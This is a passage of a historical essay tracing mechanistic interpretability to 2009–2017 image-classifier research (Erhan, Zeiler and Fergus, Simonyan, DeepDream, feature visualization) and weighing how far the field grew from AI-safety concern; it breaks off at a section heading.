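# The vision-research roots of mechanistic interpretability and its mixed safety motivation

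## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks by working out what algorithm a network has learned from the numbers inside it. Most people now encounter the field as AI safety research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) say it differs from other ways of explaining AI mainly in its ambition to reverse engineer a network completely and its strong motivation towards safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a very long survey of the field around the single question of whether understanding how models work makes them any safer.

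The first network studied in mechanistic interpretability was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. One of its harder tasks is telling a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog, and nobody thought it was dangerous. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also places the first discussion of mechanistic interpretability in work on vision models. This raises the historical question of how much of the field descends from ordinary computer vision and how much from worry about what advanced AI might do. The answer depends partly on what the early researchers were studying and partly on what counts as descent.

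### What is inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a name for what the picture shows. It learns the rules for doing this from labelled examples instead of having people write them. InceptionV1's examples came from ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs sorted by subject. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual contest gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label each one by hand with one of 1,000 categories. ImageNet held 14,197,122 images by August 2014, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them for training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds of dog among the 1,000 categories and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The many dog categories are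 one reason so many of the detectors that researchers later found inside these networks have to do with dogs.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, which won that year's contest under the name GoogLeNet. The winning entry combined the predictions of seven networks, and its top five guesses omitted the right label for 6.67% of the test images. A single network run once on each image had an error rate of 10.07% by the same measure. The team's aims were typical of a computer vision paper. They wanted high accuracy with little computation, and they limited most of their designs to 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per image so that the networks would be practical to use.

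The picture enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. It then passes through 22 layers of neurons. A neuron here is a very small calculation:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are outputs from the previous layer (or, in the first layer, pixel values). The w's are the neuron's weights, and b is a constant. An earlier neuron excites this one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. If the sum is below zero, the neuron outputs zero. Without this or another nonlinear step, the 22 layers together could compute only weighted sums of the pixel values, which a single layer could also do.

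InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same set of weights to every patch of the picture. A curve detector that works in the top left corner also works in the bottom right. One detector repeated across all positions is called a channel. The first of the network's "Inception" layers outputs a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 256 channels, so a single photograph produces a little over 200,000 activations in that layer alone. A neuron is one channel at one position, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) keeps the two terms separate, but researchers often say "neuron" when they mean the whole channel. If each channel counts as one neuron, InceptionV1 has around 10,000, which is a lot but few enough that a determined group could consider examining them all.

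Early layers respond to edges and curves, and later ones respond to things like floppy ears and wheels. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category, and a standard formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

All of this depends on the network's weights. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million of them. Training starts with weights close to random. For each batch of photographs, a procedure compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network classifies well. Its makers chose the layout and the training procedure but not the weights, and a list of 6.8 million numbers explains little about how the network classifies photographs.

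The direction in which to shift each weight comes from a gradient. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that somebody might nudge, and each slope gives the rate at which an output changes under a very small nudge. Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "Siberian husky" by 0.002. The slope for that pixel is then 0.2. Training uses the slopes of the error with respect to the weights. But anyone can hold the weights fixed and ask for the slopes with respect to the pixels instead, and a surprising amount of interpretability research grows out of that one move. Laid out as a picture, the pixel slopes make the simplest kind of saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. *Feature Visualization* takes the slopes somewhere else. Its method starts from random noise, picks a neuron, nudges every pixel in the direction that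 raises that neuron's activation, and repeats:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

After many steps, the noise becomes a picture of whatever the neuron responds to, if the researcher adds constraints that keep the image from filling with meaningless high-frequency patterns.

The same calculation works from the middle of the network. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) estimates how much a group of neurons contributed to a category's score by multiplying each neuron's activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation, then adding the results. This is an approximation because the slope describes the effect of small changes in activation, and the network may behave quite differently under larger ones.

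### Reverse engineering, loosely and strictly

Explaining a single decision means finding what in one photograph, perhaps the pixels around the muzzle, moved the network towards "Siberian husky". Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead look for the algorithm the network runs on every photograph, meaning the detectors inside the network and how the weights build each one out of simpler ones.

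*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened a long study of InceptionV1 at the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of a circle detector that the weights assemble from curve detectors. It argues that such claims can be refuted, because someone who understands the mechanism should be able to predict the effect of editing the weights. The comparison with software became prominent a year later, when researchers at Anthropic, an AI company that several of the OpenAI group had joined, likened their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

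Definitions have drifted since, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four senses of the word in use. The field's history depends on which definition is chosen. Barez and colleagues require that a study both work on a model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. Much of the early vision work would fail that test, or pass only in part, because making an image that excites a neuron shows what causes the neuron to fire but not what the neuron does for the rest of the network. If any inspection of a network's insides counts, the field goes back at least to the 1980s, and neither vision researchers nor safety researchers founded it. A definition based on the aim of reverse engineering falls somewhere between these, and has the advantage of matching what the people who popularised the term thought they were doing.

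### Reasons for looking inside

Safety-motivated work is work that people do or fund because they fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm or act against its makers' intentions. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "safety", which also covers the work of an engineer who wants a driverless car to notice pedestrians but has no view about catastrophe. Mainstream vision research is work on image models that the computer vision and machine learning community does for its usual goals, such as better scores on shared tests or lower cost, and judges by those goals.

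Research can be motivated by safety and also belong to vision research, because the first is a motive and the second is a community with its own standards. Someone deeply worried about AI catastrophe can publish a mainstream vision paper. Researchers also have many other reasons to study the inside of a network.

The most practical is debugging. The activation atlas work found that pasting a picture of a baseball into a photograph can switch InceptionV1's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and the atlas shows why. A related hope is accuracy, since an engineer who can see that a layer has learned something useless has a hint about how to redesign it. Then there are fairness and the law. A bank that turns down a loan may have to say why, and Bereska and Gavves list compliance, trust and the detection of bias among the uses of methods that trace a decision to its inputs. (For most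 of these purposes an account of the single decision is enough, and nobody needs the whole algorithm.)

Curiosity is another motive, and outsiders may underrate it. Barez and colleagues point out that artificial networks are unusually convenient for studying how a complicated system works, because researchers can observe and alter every internal state, which they cannot do in a brain. They add that a network trained on chess or Go may have found strategies its developers did not anticipate, and that people might learn from them.

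Published papers often don't help distinguish these motives. *Feature Visualization* opens by noting "a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans", words that either a safety researcher or a bank's compliance officer could have written. One researcher can also have several motives. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are fairly critical of how the field has behaved, still think that researchers on both sides of the divide they describe share a sense of social responsibility, curiosity and a wish for better tools.

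### Four kinds of ancestry

A research field's techniques, concepts, funding and researchers' motives can all have different origins. Much of the disagreement about where mechanistic interpretability came from seems to me to arise because each account covers only one of these.

 

The evidence for where techniques came from is citations and the methods themselves. *Feature Visualization* credits the core idea of optimising an image to excite a neuron to a 2009 report whose first author, Dumitru Erhan, later helped to build InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues write that all their work on that network is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google. Such explicit credit is strong evidence, but citations record what authors knew about and chose to credit, which may not show where a method began. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a case from language-model research in which a popular guide credited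 a 2022 paper with activation patching (copying activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes), although two papers had used it in 2020. Resemblance between methods can also mislead. Barez and colleagues include work from 1986 in the field's history with the benefit of hindsight, but an earlier method can resemble a later one without having influenced it.

Concepts are harder to trace because people often borrow them without citing a source. Olah and colleagues say that parts of their central claims are not new, and that they took the idea of a circuit motif, a pattern that recurs across many circuits, from systems biology. They also thank several neuroscientists, including Bruno Olshausen. Barez and colleagues count his 1996 work on sparse coding among the foundations of one of the field's main later tools. So some of the field's ideas came from neither vision research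 nor safety work. Vocabulary is a poor guide to these origins. In 2017, some papers used "feature visualization" for what others called attribution or saliency maps, so a keyword search would mix methods that a historian wants to separate.

What people wrote at the time is the best evidence of their motives, but they may have tailored it to their readers. The main text of *Zoom In* discusses microscopes, cells and the natural sciences, and gives no AI-risk motive. That is some evidence that curiosity was a real motive, but weaker evidence that worry was absent, since an essay meant to win over sceptical machine learning researchers might well leave it out. A discussion of the essay on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Zoom In*, gives a second-hand report of Chris Olah's belief that machine learning should seek understanding first and foremost, as the natural sciences do, which is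 consistent with curiosity as a motive.

Later recollections fill some gaps but have their own problems. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah confirmed in 2024 that he had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. There is no particular reason to doubt this account, which matches the state of the field in 2020. But he gave it four years later, when he was a co-founder of Anthropic and the field had a reputation as safety research. People in that position can come to remember their earlier work as leading more directly to the present than it did. The recollection also explains Olah's choice of term but not his reasons for doing the work.

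Institutional ties are the most clearly documented. *Zoom In* lists six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI, and thanks the company for its support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists employers including the safety organisations Apollo Research and METR, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and Tel Aviv University. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities tied to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, have given millions in grants for this research.

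Motives inferred directly from such records are often wrong. An employee's reasons for doing the work may differ from the employer's mission, and a student may take a safety grant because it is the grant on offer. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, only half joking, that the money and free pizza help explain why researchers with no prior tie to the safety community adopted the label. A listed affiliation may also not be where the work was done. According to a note in *Open Problems*, one author listed under Anthropic did the work before joining.

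The four can differ within a single paper. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), written from Miramar College, studies an old Google image classifier that comes from mainstream vision research. It uses a tool that became popular through work on language models at Anthropic, a safety-minded company. The author's motive is unknown.

In their own history, Saphra and Wiegreffe class a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the associated AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what their makers intend. This is a sensible way to describe two social groups, as they wanted to do, but it would be circular as a test of the field's origins. A field defined by its members' ties to the safety community will appear to have come from that community, however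 much its techniques owe to image-classification research.

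## Vision researchers look inside image classifiers, 2009 to 2014

Before 2009, researchers who wanted to see what a neural network had learned mostly looked at its first layer. Each neuron there takes its input directly from the pixels, so researchers could display its weights as a small picture, called a filter, of the pattern the neuron responds to most strongly. Networks trained on handwritten digits often had filters shaped like pen strokes, and networks trained on photographs had filters shaped like edges. Neurons in deeper layers take their input from other neurons, so their weights don't form such a picture.

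Neuroscientists had faced much the same problem with brains. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the usual approach to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. A researcher can do the same with a network by running many pictures through it and keeping the ones that most strongly activate a given neuron. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the top picture shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch.

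### Climbing towards what a neuron prefers

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, did without the collection of pictures. Working at the Université de Montréal, they treated the search as an optimisation problem:

x* = the input x that maximises h(x), among all inputs with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the total input to the chosen neuron, ‖x‖ is the length of the list of pixel values (the square root of the sum of their squares), and ρ is a fixed number. Without the fixed length, the easiest way to increase h(x) would be to keep raising the contrast. For a first-layer neuron the solution is its filter, rescaled, so the method extends the older practice to deeper layers.

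The team started from random pixels and used gradient ascent, as later feature visualization does, and rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images after every step. Their networks were small and were not classifiers. They learned without labels from handwritten digits or patches of photographs only 12 pixels wide, in some cases by restoring images corrupted with noise.

A third-layer neuron is a complicated function of its input, so searches for the pattern that most excites it could have ended in different places depending on where they started. From nine random starts, most searches reached roughly the same pattern. Some patterns looked like half-formed digits and others like corners, and each mostly excited its own neuron rather than its neighbours. When the team widened the patches to 20 pixels, the searches no longer agreed. The team suspected that the method had worked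 only because the earlier pictures were so simple.

Their stated reason was that researchers compared deep networks by numerical scores and had few ways to compare what the networks had learned. They hoped to help colleagues understand "more of how and why deep architectures work". In one of their own networks, for example, the first-layer filters looked poor enough that they might have dismissed the network, but the deeper layers had learned something interesting.

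*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) applied the same kind of optimisation to a much larger network at Google. The network had a billion connections and trained for three days on 1,000 machines, using one unlabelled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. It learned to reconstruct its input under a penalty that favoured sparse activity. The team called it a sparse autoencoder, but it worked on photographs, while the later interpretability tool of that name works on another network's activations.

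To find out whether any neuron had come to detect faces, the team ran 37,000 test images through the network and used a cut-off to turn each neuron's activation into a yes-or-no answer. About a third of the images showed faces, so always answering "no" would have been right 64.8% of the time. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. On a test set with the same proportions, the best neuron for cat faces, soon known as the "cat neuron", was right 74.8% of the time, which is far from reliable. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the same test images to pick the best neuron and the best of 20 cut-offs. A control experiment is more convincing evidence of face detection. When the researchers removed every training frame in which standard software found a face, the best face neuron's accuracy dropped to 72.5%, slightly below that of a simple filter.

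The optimised images, of a human face and a cat's face, served as a check on these results. The paper was about learning without labels, which are expensive to collect. The researchers also wanted to test an old conjecture from neuroscience, that the brain has "grandmother neurons" tuned to one kind of thing or even one person, and to ask whether a baby could learn to group faces without anyone telling it to. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, announced the cat neuron to the public with the words "to our amusement". They said they wanted more accurate machine learning and better everyday tools.

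### Pictures that improved a competition entry

In 2012 a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Few people could say why it worked so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and argued that without such understanding, researchers could build better models only by trial and error.

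Their tool, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, works backwards from a single activation to the pixels. The researcher shows the trained network a photograph, picks an activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and then repeats these steps down through the layers:

1. Undo the pooling. A pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and discards its position. The deconvnet records those positions on the way up and uses them to put the values back on the way down.
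2. Set any negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
3. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread each value back over the places that fed into it.

The result looks like a fragment of the photograph, with the parts that excited the neuron standing out. For each channel they displayed, Zeiler and Fergus made one such picture for each of its nine strongest activations and set the pictures beside the original patches. One channel's patches seemed to have nothing in common until the pictures showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. They saw corners in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

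The same pictures revealed faults in Krizhevsky's network. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and its second layer contained artefacts caused by moving the filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and halved the step. This lowered the error of a single network by 1.7 percentage points, and a combination of six networks reached 14.8%. One of the six also had wider middle layers, so the changes prompted by the pictures don't fully account for that figure. Russakovsky and colleagues report that Clarifai, which won the 2013 classification contest, chose its network designs using this visualisation technique. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives Clarifai's error as 11.7%.

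Zeiler and Fergus also tested the network by occlusion, sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording how the output changed at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, yet covering the wheel changed the output more. A strongly active channel may therefore matter less to the decision than a weaker one, which is a problem for anyone who explains a network by listing its most active neurons.

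### Two pictures from one gradient

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford used gradients to make two kinds of picture. They wanted to learn what aspects of visual appearance a classifier had captured and to locate objects in photographs, which was another task in the ImageNet contest.

Their class image is Erhan's method applied to the output layer of an ImageNet classifier. If S(x) is the score for a class such as "dalmatian", the method looks for the image that maximises

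S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where the penalty, whose strength is λ, takes the place of Erhan's fixed length. The labels had made this easier than it was for Le's team, because a classifier's designers already know which output stands for which class. Simonyan and colleagues used the score before the softmax, since an optimiser can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others.

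Their saliency map starts from a particular photograph x₀ instead. Close to x₀, the score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of S at x₀

The map shows the size of each pixel's slope, ignoring its sign and taking the largest of the three colour values. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues credit a 2010 paper on explaining individual classifications with a similar technique. They used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%. They had not trained their network to locate objects, but it still beat their own entry from the previous year, which had used location labels.

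A toy case shows how close the two pictures are. Take an image with three pixels and a network that only computes a weighted sum, S(x) = w·x, with w = (2, −1, 0). The gradient is (2, −1, 0) for every image. For the class image, the quantity to maximise is

2x₁ − x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

Every slope is zero at the peak, so 2 − 2λx₁ = 0, −1 − 2λx₂ = 0 and −2λx₃ = 0, which gives x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, x is (2, −1, 0), the same as the gradient. A larger λ gives a fainter copy of the same pattern.

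A deep network breaks this agreement because its neurons switch on and off. Suppose the score comes from two neurons, each with a cut-off at zero:

S(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 3x₃ − 1)

| Image | Neurons switched on | Gradient of S |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A: (1, 0, 0) | the first | (2, −1, 0) |
| Photograph B: (0, 1, 1) | the second | (0, 0, 3) |
| Best class image with λ = 0.5: (2, −1, 3) | both | (2, −1, 3) |

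The class image still equals the gradient divided by 2λ, but only if the gradient is measured at the class image itself. A real photograph may be far from that point and switch on different neurons, which changes the gradient. The saliency map is therefore specific to one photograph, unlike the class image, which is not tied to any.

Saliency maps and class images can both mislead. The third pixel in photograph A has a slope of zero, so the saliency map marks it as irrelevant, although brightening it beyond one third would raise the score. A climb that starts at photograph A also never changes the third pixel, so it stops at (2, −1, 0) and misses the better peak. Erhan's team used nine random starts to check for this sort of failure. Class images from real networks could also be ambiguous. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image made for "bell pepper" might contain several scattered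 pieces of pepper, leaving it unclear whether the network had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny green skin.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet does nearly the same calculation as an ordinary gradient. The pooling and filtering steps match, and the two methods differ only at the cut-off. There, the gradient passes a value back wherever the neuron was on for that photograph, while the deconvnet passes it back wherever the returning value is positive.

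Later researchers developed the two pictures separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that gradient-based saliency was the dominant interpretability method in computer vision by 2020, though a series of critical tests had already made researchers increasingly sceptical of it. The class image led to work at Google on making optimised images legible, and then to the study of circuits. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish that study from saliency maps, although both approaches went back to the same vision paper.

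### Random directions and fooled networks

Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy, who led the InceptionV1 paper the following year, published two awkward findings with six co-authors, including Erhan and Fergus.

One concerned the habit of studying neurons one at a time. A researcher can also study a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations, and look for the pictures that score highest on the mixture. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight falls on one member. As *Feature Visualization* reports, Szegedy's group found that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single neurons. Perhaps the network stores information in mixtures, in which case the neuron is the wrong thing to examine. Or perhaps people can find a theme in almost any handful of pictures, and then much of the evidence for meaningful neurons is weaker than it looks. (Later measurements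 partly restored the single neuron's standing.)

The other finding was that a tiny change to a photograph, often too small to notice, could make a network give a completely different answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe an example in which a network labeled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus an "ostrich". The procedure for finding these changes is closely related to feature visualization, but it starts from a real photograph and alters it to produce a wrong answer.

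Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to how close to linear the networks are. In the three-pixel toy, where the score is 2x₁ − x₂, moving each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score adds only 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 0.03. An image for InceptionV1 contains 150,528 numbers, so if the slopes had an average size of 1, the same change to each number would add about 1,505. Goodfellow and colleagues thought near-linearity also explained what they considered the most intriguing fact about such images, that they often fool networks with other designs and other training data. Goodfellow (2018) later suggested that few people had cared about the weakness before because, until about 2013, machine learning systems made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that another mistake wasn't interesting.

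### Object detectors that nobody asked for

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked people to name a theme and then count the exceptions, which is a useful check if people can see themes anywhere. The MIT team studied a network that sorted 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its training labels named the place but not the objects in it. The researchers chose scenes because they give a clearer test than objects do. Everyone knows that bedrooms contain beds, but it is hard to say which parts of a dog a network ought to use.

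They began with photographs that the network classified correctly. From each one, they repeatedly removed the object or region whose loss lowered the score least, and stopped when the network got the answer wrong. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the window in 21%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96%.

They then asked what single neurons responded to. For each neuron, they took the pictures that activated it most and covered small patches at about 5,000 positions in each to find the region responsible. In the last convolutional stage, these regions averaged 72 pixels across, compared with the 195 pixels that could in principle have affected the neuron. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk viewed 60 of these cropped regions per neuron, named what they had in common, and marked any that did not fit. The researchers added decoys to catch careless answers. In each layer,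 roughly 60% of the neurons had a label that fitted more than 75% of their images.

Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional stage, 141 detected objects, including fifteen that detected buildings and six that each detected a different type of lamp. The number of channels that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for telling one kind of scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a set of labelled scenes (0.54). These results are good evidence that training on one task can produce recognisable detectors for something else. They are weaker evidence about how the network uses those detectors, because the workers saw only each channel's strongest responses and nobody traced the weights from a lamp detector to the answer "bedroom".

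Zhou and colleagues said they looked inside networks to help computer vision keep progressing. They also saw a practical benefit in a single network that could name a scene and locate objects in it at the same time.

### What the researchers were worried about

Erhan, Le, Zeiler and Fergus, Simonyan, Zhou and their co-authors do not mention catastrophic AI risk in these papers. Their stated reasons explain the work quite well. Zeiler and Fergus said they wanted better models and used their pictures to build one, and Simonyan's team entered its saliency maps in a contest. The work also had ordinary science funding, from the US National Science Foundation at New York University and MIT and from the European Research Council at Oxford.

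The closest thing to a safety concern came from the images that fooled networks. Nguyen and colleagues write that such images revealed "huge security and reliability concerns" and prompted much research on attacks and defences. The concern was that someone could trick a classifier or that it would fail in use, which is quite different from the fear that advanced AI would act against its makers' intentions.

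## DeepDream and feature visualization at Google, 2015 to 2017

DeepDream began as a side project of Alexander Mordvintsev, a self-described "computer vision guy" in Google's Zurich office, where he worked on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. Google let its engineers spend a day a week on other projects, and he used his to study the middle layers of image classifiers. Arthur I. Miller, drawing on conversations with Mordvintsev, writes in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev was motivated by curiosity and had become obsessed with why such networks worked at all.

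Mordvintsev started from research at Oxford, probably Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi's, which took the activations that a photograph produced in some layer and searched for an image that would reproduce them. He chose to strengthen the activations instead. Just after midnight on 18 May 2015, he woke up thinking he had heard an intruder, found nobody, and wrote the code. By two in the morning he had a picture of a cat with extra eyes on its head and haunches and dog-like features all over its body. He posted several images on an internal Google site while it was still afternoon for his colleagues in California, and they spread quickly.

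In 2009, Erhan's team held a network's weights fixed while changing the image, a method Miller describes as Mordvintsev's great idea. Mordvintsev changed what was maximised and started from a photograph instead of noise.

### How DeepDream works

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented the method in *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog. Chris Olah was an intern at Google at the time. The post starts with class images like Simonyan's. The team got poor pictures of a banana until it also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

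The dreamlike pictures came from a second procedure, which needs no chosen class:

1. Feed a photograph into the network and stop at some middle layer.
2. Square every activation in that layer and add up the squares.
3. Nudge each pixel in the direction that increases the total, then repeat with the altered photograph.

The squares matter. If the activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, the slope of the total with respect to a pixel is

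2a₁ × (slope of a₁) + 2a₂ × (slope of a₂) + …

A neuron with an activation of 3 therefore affects the pixels three times as strongly as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1, and a neuron with an activation of 0 has no effect. Mordvintsev and colleagues described the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Suppose a cloud slightly excites a bird detector. The first step makes the cloud a little more like a bird, which raises the detector's activation and strengthens its effect on the next step. After many steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky.

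Early layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns, while later layers produced whole objects, often animals because the training photographs were mostly of animals. The results also depended on the starting picture. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

In the class images for "dumbbell", every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached, which suggested a possible fault in the network. The team guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it. That is plausible, but the team reported no test of it in the post. The images are evidence that an arm raises the dumbbell score, but they don't show whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor. Covering the arms in real photographs, as Zeiler and Fergus had covered a Pomeranian's face, would have been a more direct check.

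In the post, the team gave reasons for the work similar to those in the earlier vision papers. They wrote that people understood "surprisingly little" about why some models worked and others didn't, and that pictures might help engineers improve a network's design and check what it had learned. They also wondered whether artists could use the technique and whether it might reveal something about creativity. They did not mention catastrophic risk. Two weeks later, in *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in response to questions from programmers and artists, and asked people to tag their pictures #deepdream.

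### Choosing what to maximise

Olah, Mordvintsev and their colleague Ludwig Schubert turned the technique into a research method in 2017 with *Feature Visualization*, which Google's announcement describes as building on DeepDream and "lots of work by others since". The article includes a picture for every channel in InceptionV1's main layers.

The first decision for anyone using the method is what to maximise.

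| Quantity to maximise | What the picture is meant to show |
|---|---|
| One neuron's activation | What excites a detector at one position |
| One channel's activations at all positions | What excites that detector anywhere in the image |
| The squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer already responds to (DeepDream) |
| A class score before the softmax | What counts as evidence for the class |
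| A class probability after the softmax | What favours the class over its rivals |

The team used the channel version for most of its pictures. For whole classes, it preferred to optimise the score before the softmax, as Simonyan's group had. *Feature Visualization* suggests a possible reason beyond the one that group gave, that the softmax simply makes optimisation harder. However, the team had tried a mathematically equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimise, and the pictures were no better, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

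### Why the first pictures are full of noise

Without further constraints, the method fills the image with fine-grained, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron. The article calls the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". The patterns seem closely related to the tiny alterations that Szegedy's group had used to fool classifiers.

The team did not fully understand where the patterns came from, but it traced part of the problem to layers whose filters skip pixels. Imagine a row of seven pixels and a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. If all the weights are 1 and the goal is to increase the sum of the three outputs, the slopes for the seven pixels are

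1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

Pixels 3 and 5 have twice the slope of their neighbours only because two filter positions overlap there. Every step of the climb adds some of this striped pattern to the image, whatever the neuron detects. In two dimensions the stripes become a checkerboard. Pooling layers produce similar patterns.

Researchers had tried many remedies by 2017, and the article arranges them by how strongly they constrain the image.

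Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi had penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had blurred the image at every step. Both approaches also discourage edges, which are sharp changes that a neuron may respond to. Mike Tyka, the third author of the DeepDream posts, used a kind of blurring that preserves edges better.

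Another remedy is to move the image slightly before each step. A pattern of noise often depends on how it lines up with the filters, so it loses its effect when the image shifts by a few pixels, whereas a dog's ear remains recognizable. At each of 2,560 steps, the 2017 recipe shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and then shifted it again by up to eight pixels, choosing new amounts each time.

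The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen and collaborators searched only the images such a network could generate. Their results were the most realistic, but a viewer could not easily tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the image generator.

### Climbing in waves instead of pixels

The article's main technical contribution was to change what the optimiser adjusts. Any image can be written as a sum of coarse waves (slow changes from light to dark across the whole picture) and fine ones, which is called its Fourier representation. Photographs contain much more energy in coarse waves than in fine ones, but adjusting pixels directly does not account for this difference.

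The team described the strength of each wave as w × z, where w is a fixed number, larger for coarse waves, and z is the number that the optimiser adjusts. Suppose that strengthening a wave raises the neuron's activation at a rate g. The slope with respect to z is then w × g, so one step of plain gradient ascent changes z by

step size × w × g

and changes the strength of the wave by w times that, or

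step size × w² × g

With w = 1 for a coarse wave, w = 0.1 for a fine one, and the same g for both, the fine wave grows a hundred times more slowly. (The team used the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps, so the actual ratio would be different.) A fine wave can still grow if the gradient keeps pushing it, so edges are more likely to form than under blurring. The team treated colour similarly. It measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs, then adjusted combinations of them that do not vary together.

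With the change of variables, the images looked much better and took shape faster. The change alters the path of the optimization but not the location of the maxima, so it was unclear whether it only sped up the optimization or also led it to different maxima. The team's images kept improving with many more steps, which suggests that the optimization had not finished and that the change only sped it up. But the change also reduced the noise when every other method of reducing it was turned off, which suggests that it led to different maxima as well.

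### Whose method was it?

The article is a good record of where the method came from because it lists ten earlier works and what each contributed. Five are by university groups: Erhan's 2009 report, Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty, and three papers by Nguyen with Yosinski, Clune and others. Three more are by the DeepDream team, and the remaining two are the 2013 paper by Szegedy's mixed group and a web page by Audun Øygard visualising GoogLeNet's classes. The authors chose the list themselves, but they had little reason to overstate how much they drew on earlier work.

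The division of work within the team also points to computer vision. According to the article's note on contributions, Mordvintsev found in earlier work that evening out the frequencies in the gradient had a "radical effect", and Olah then recast this as a change of basis. Mordvintsev also introduced the diversity term and wrote the code for all the experiments, while Olah drafted most of the text. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released a tidied version of the code as a library called Lucid, which they described as "building off our work on DeepDream".

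### The neuron for cats, foxes and cars

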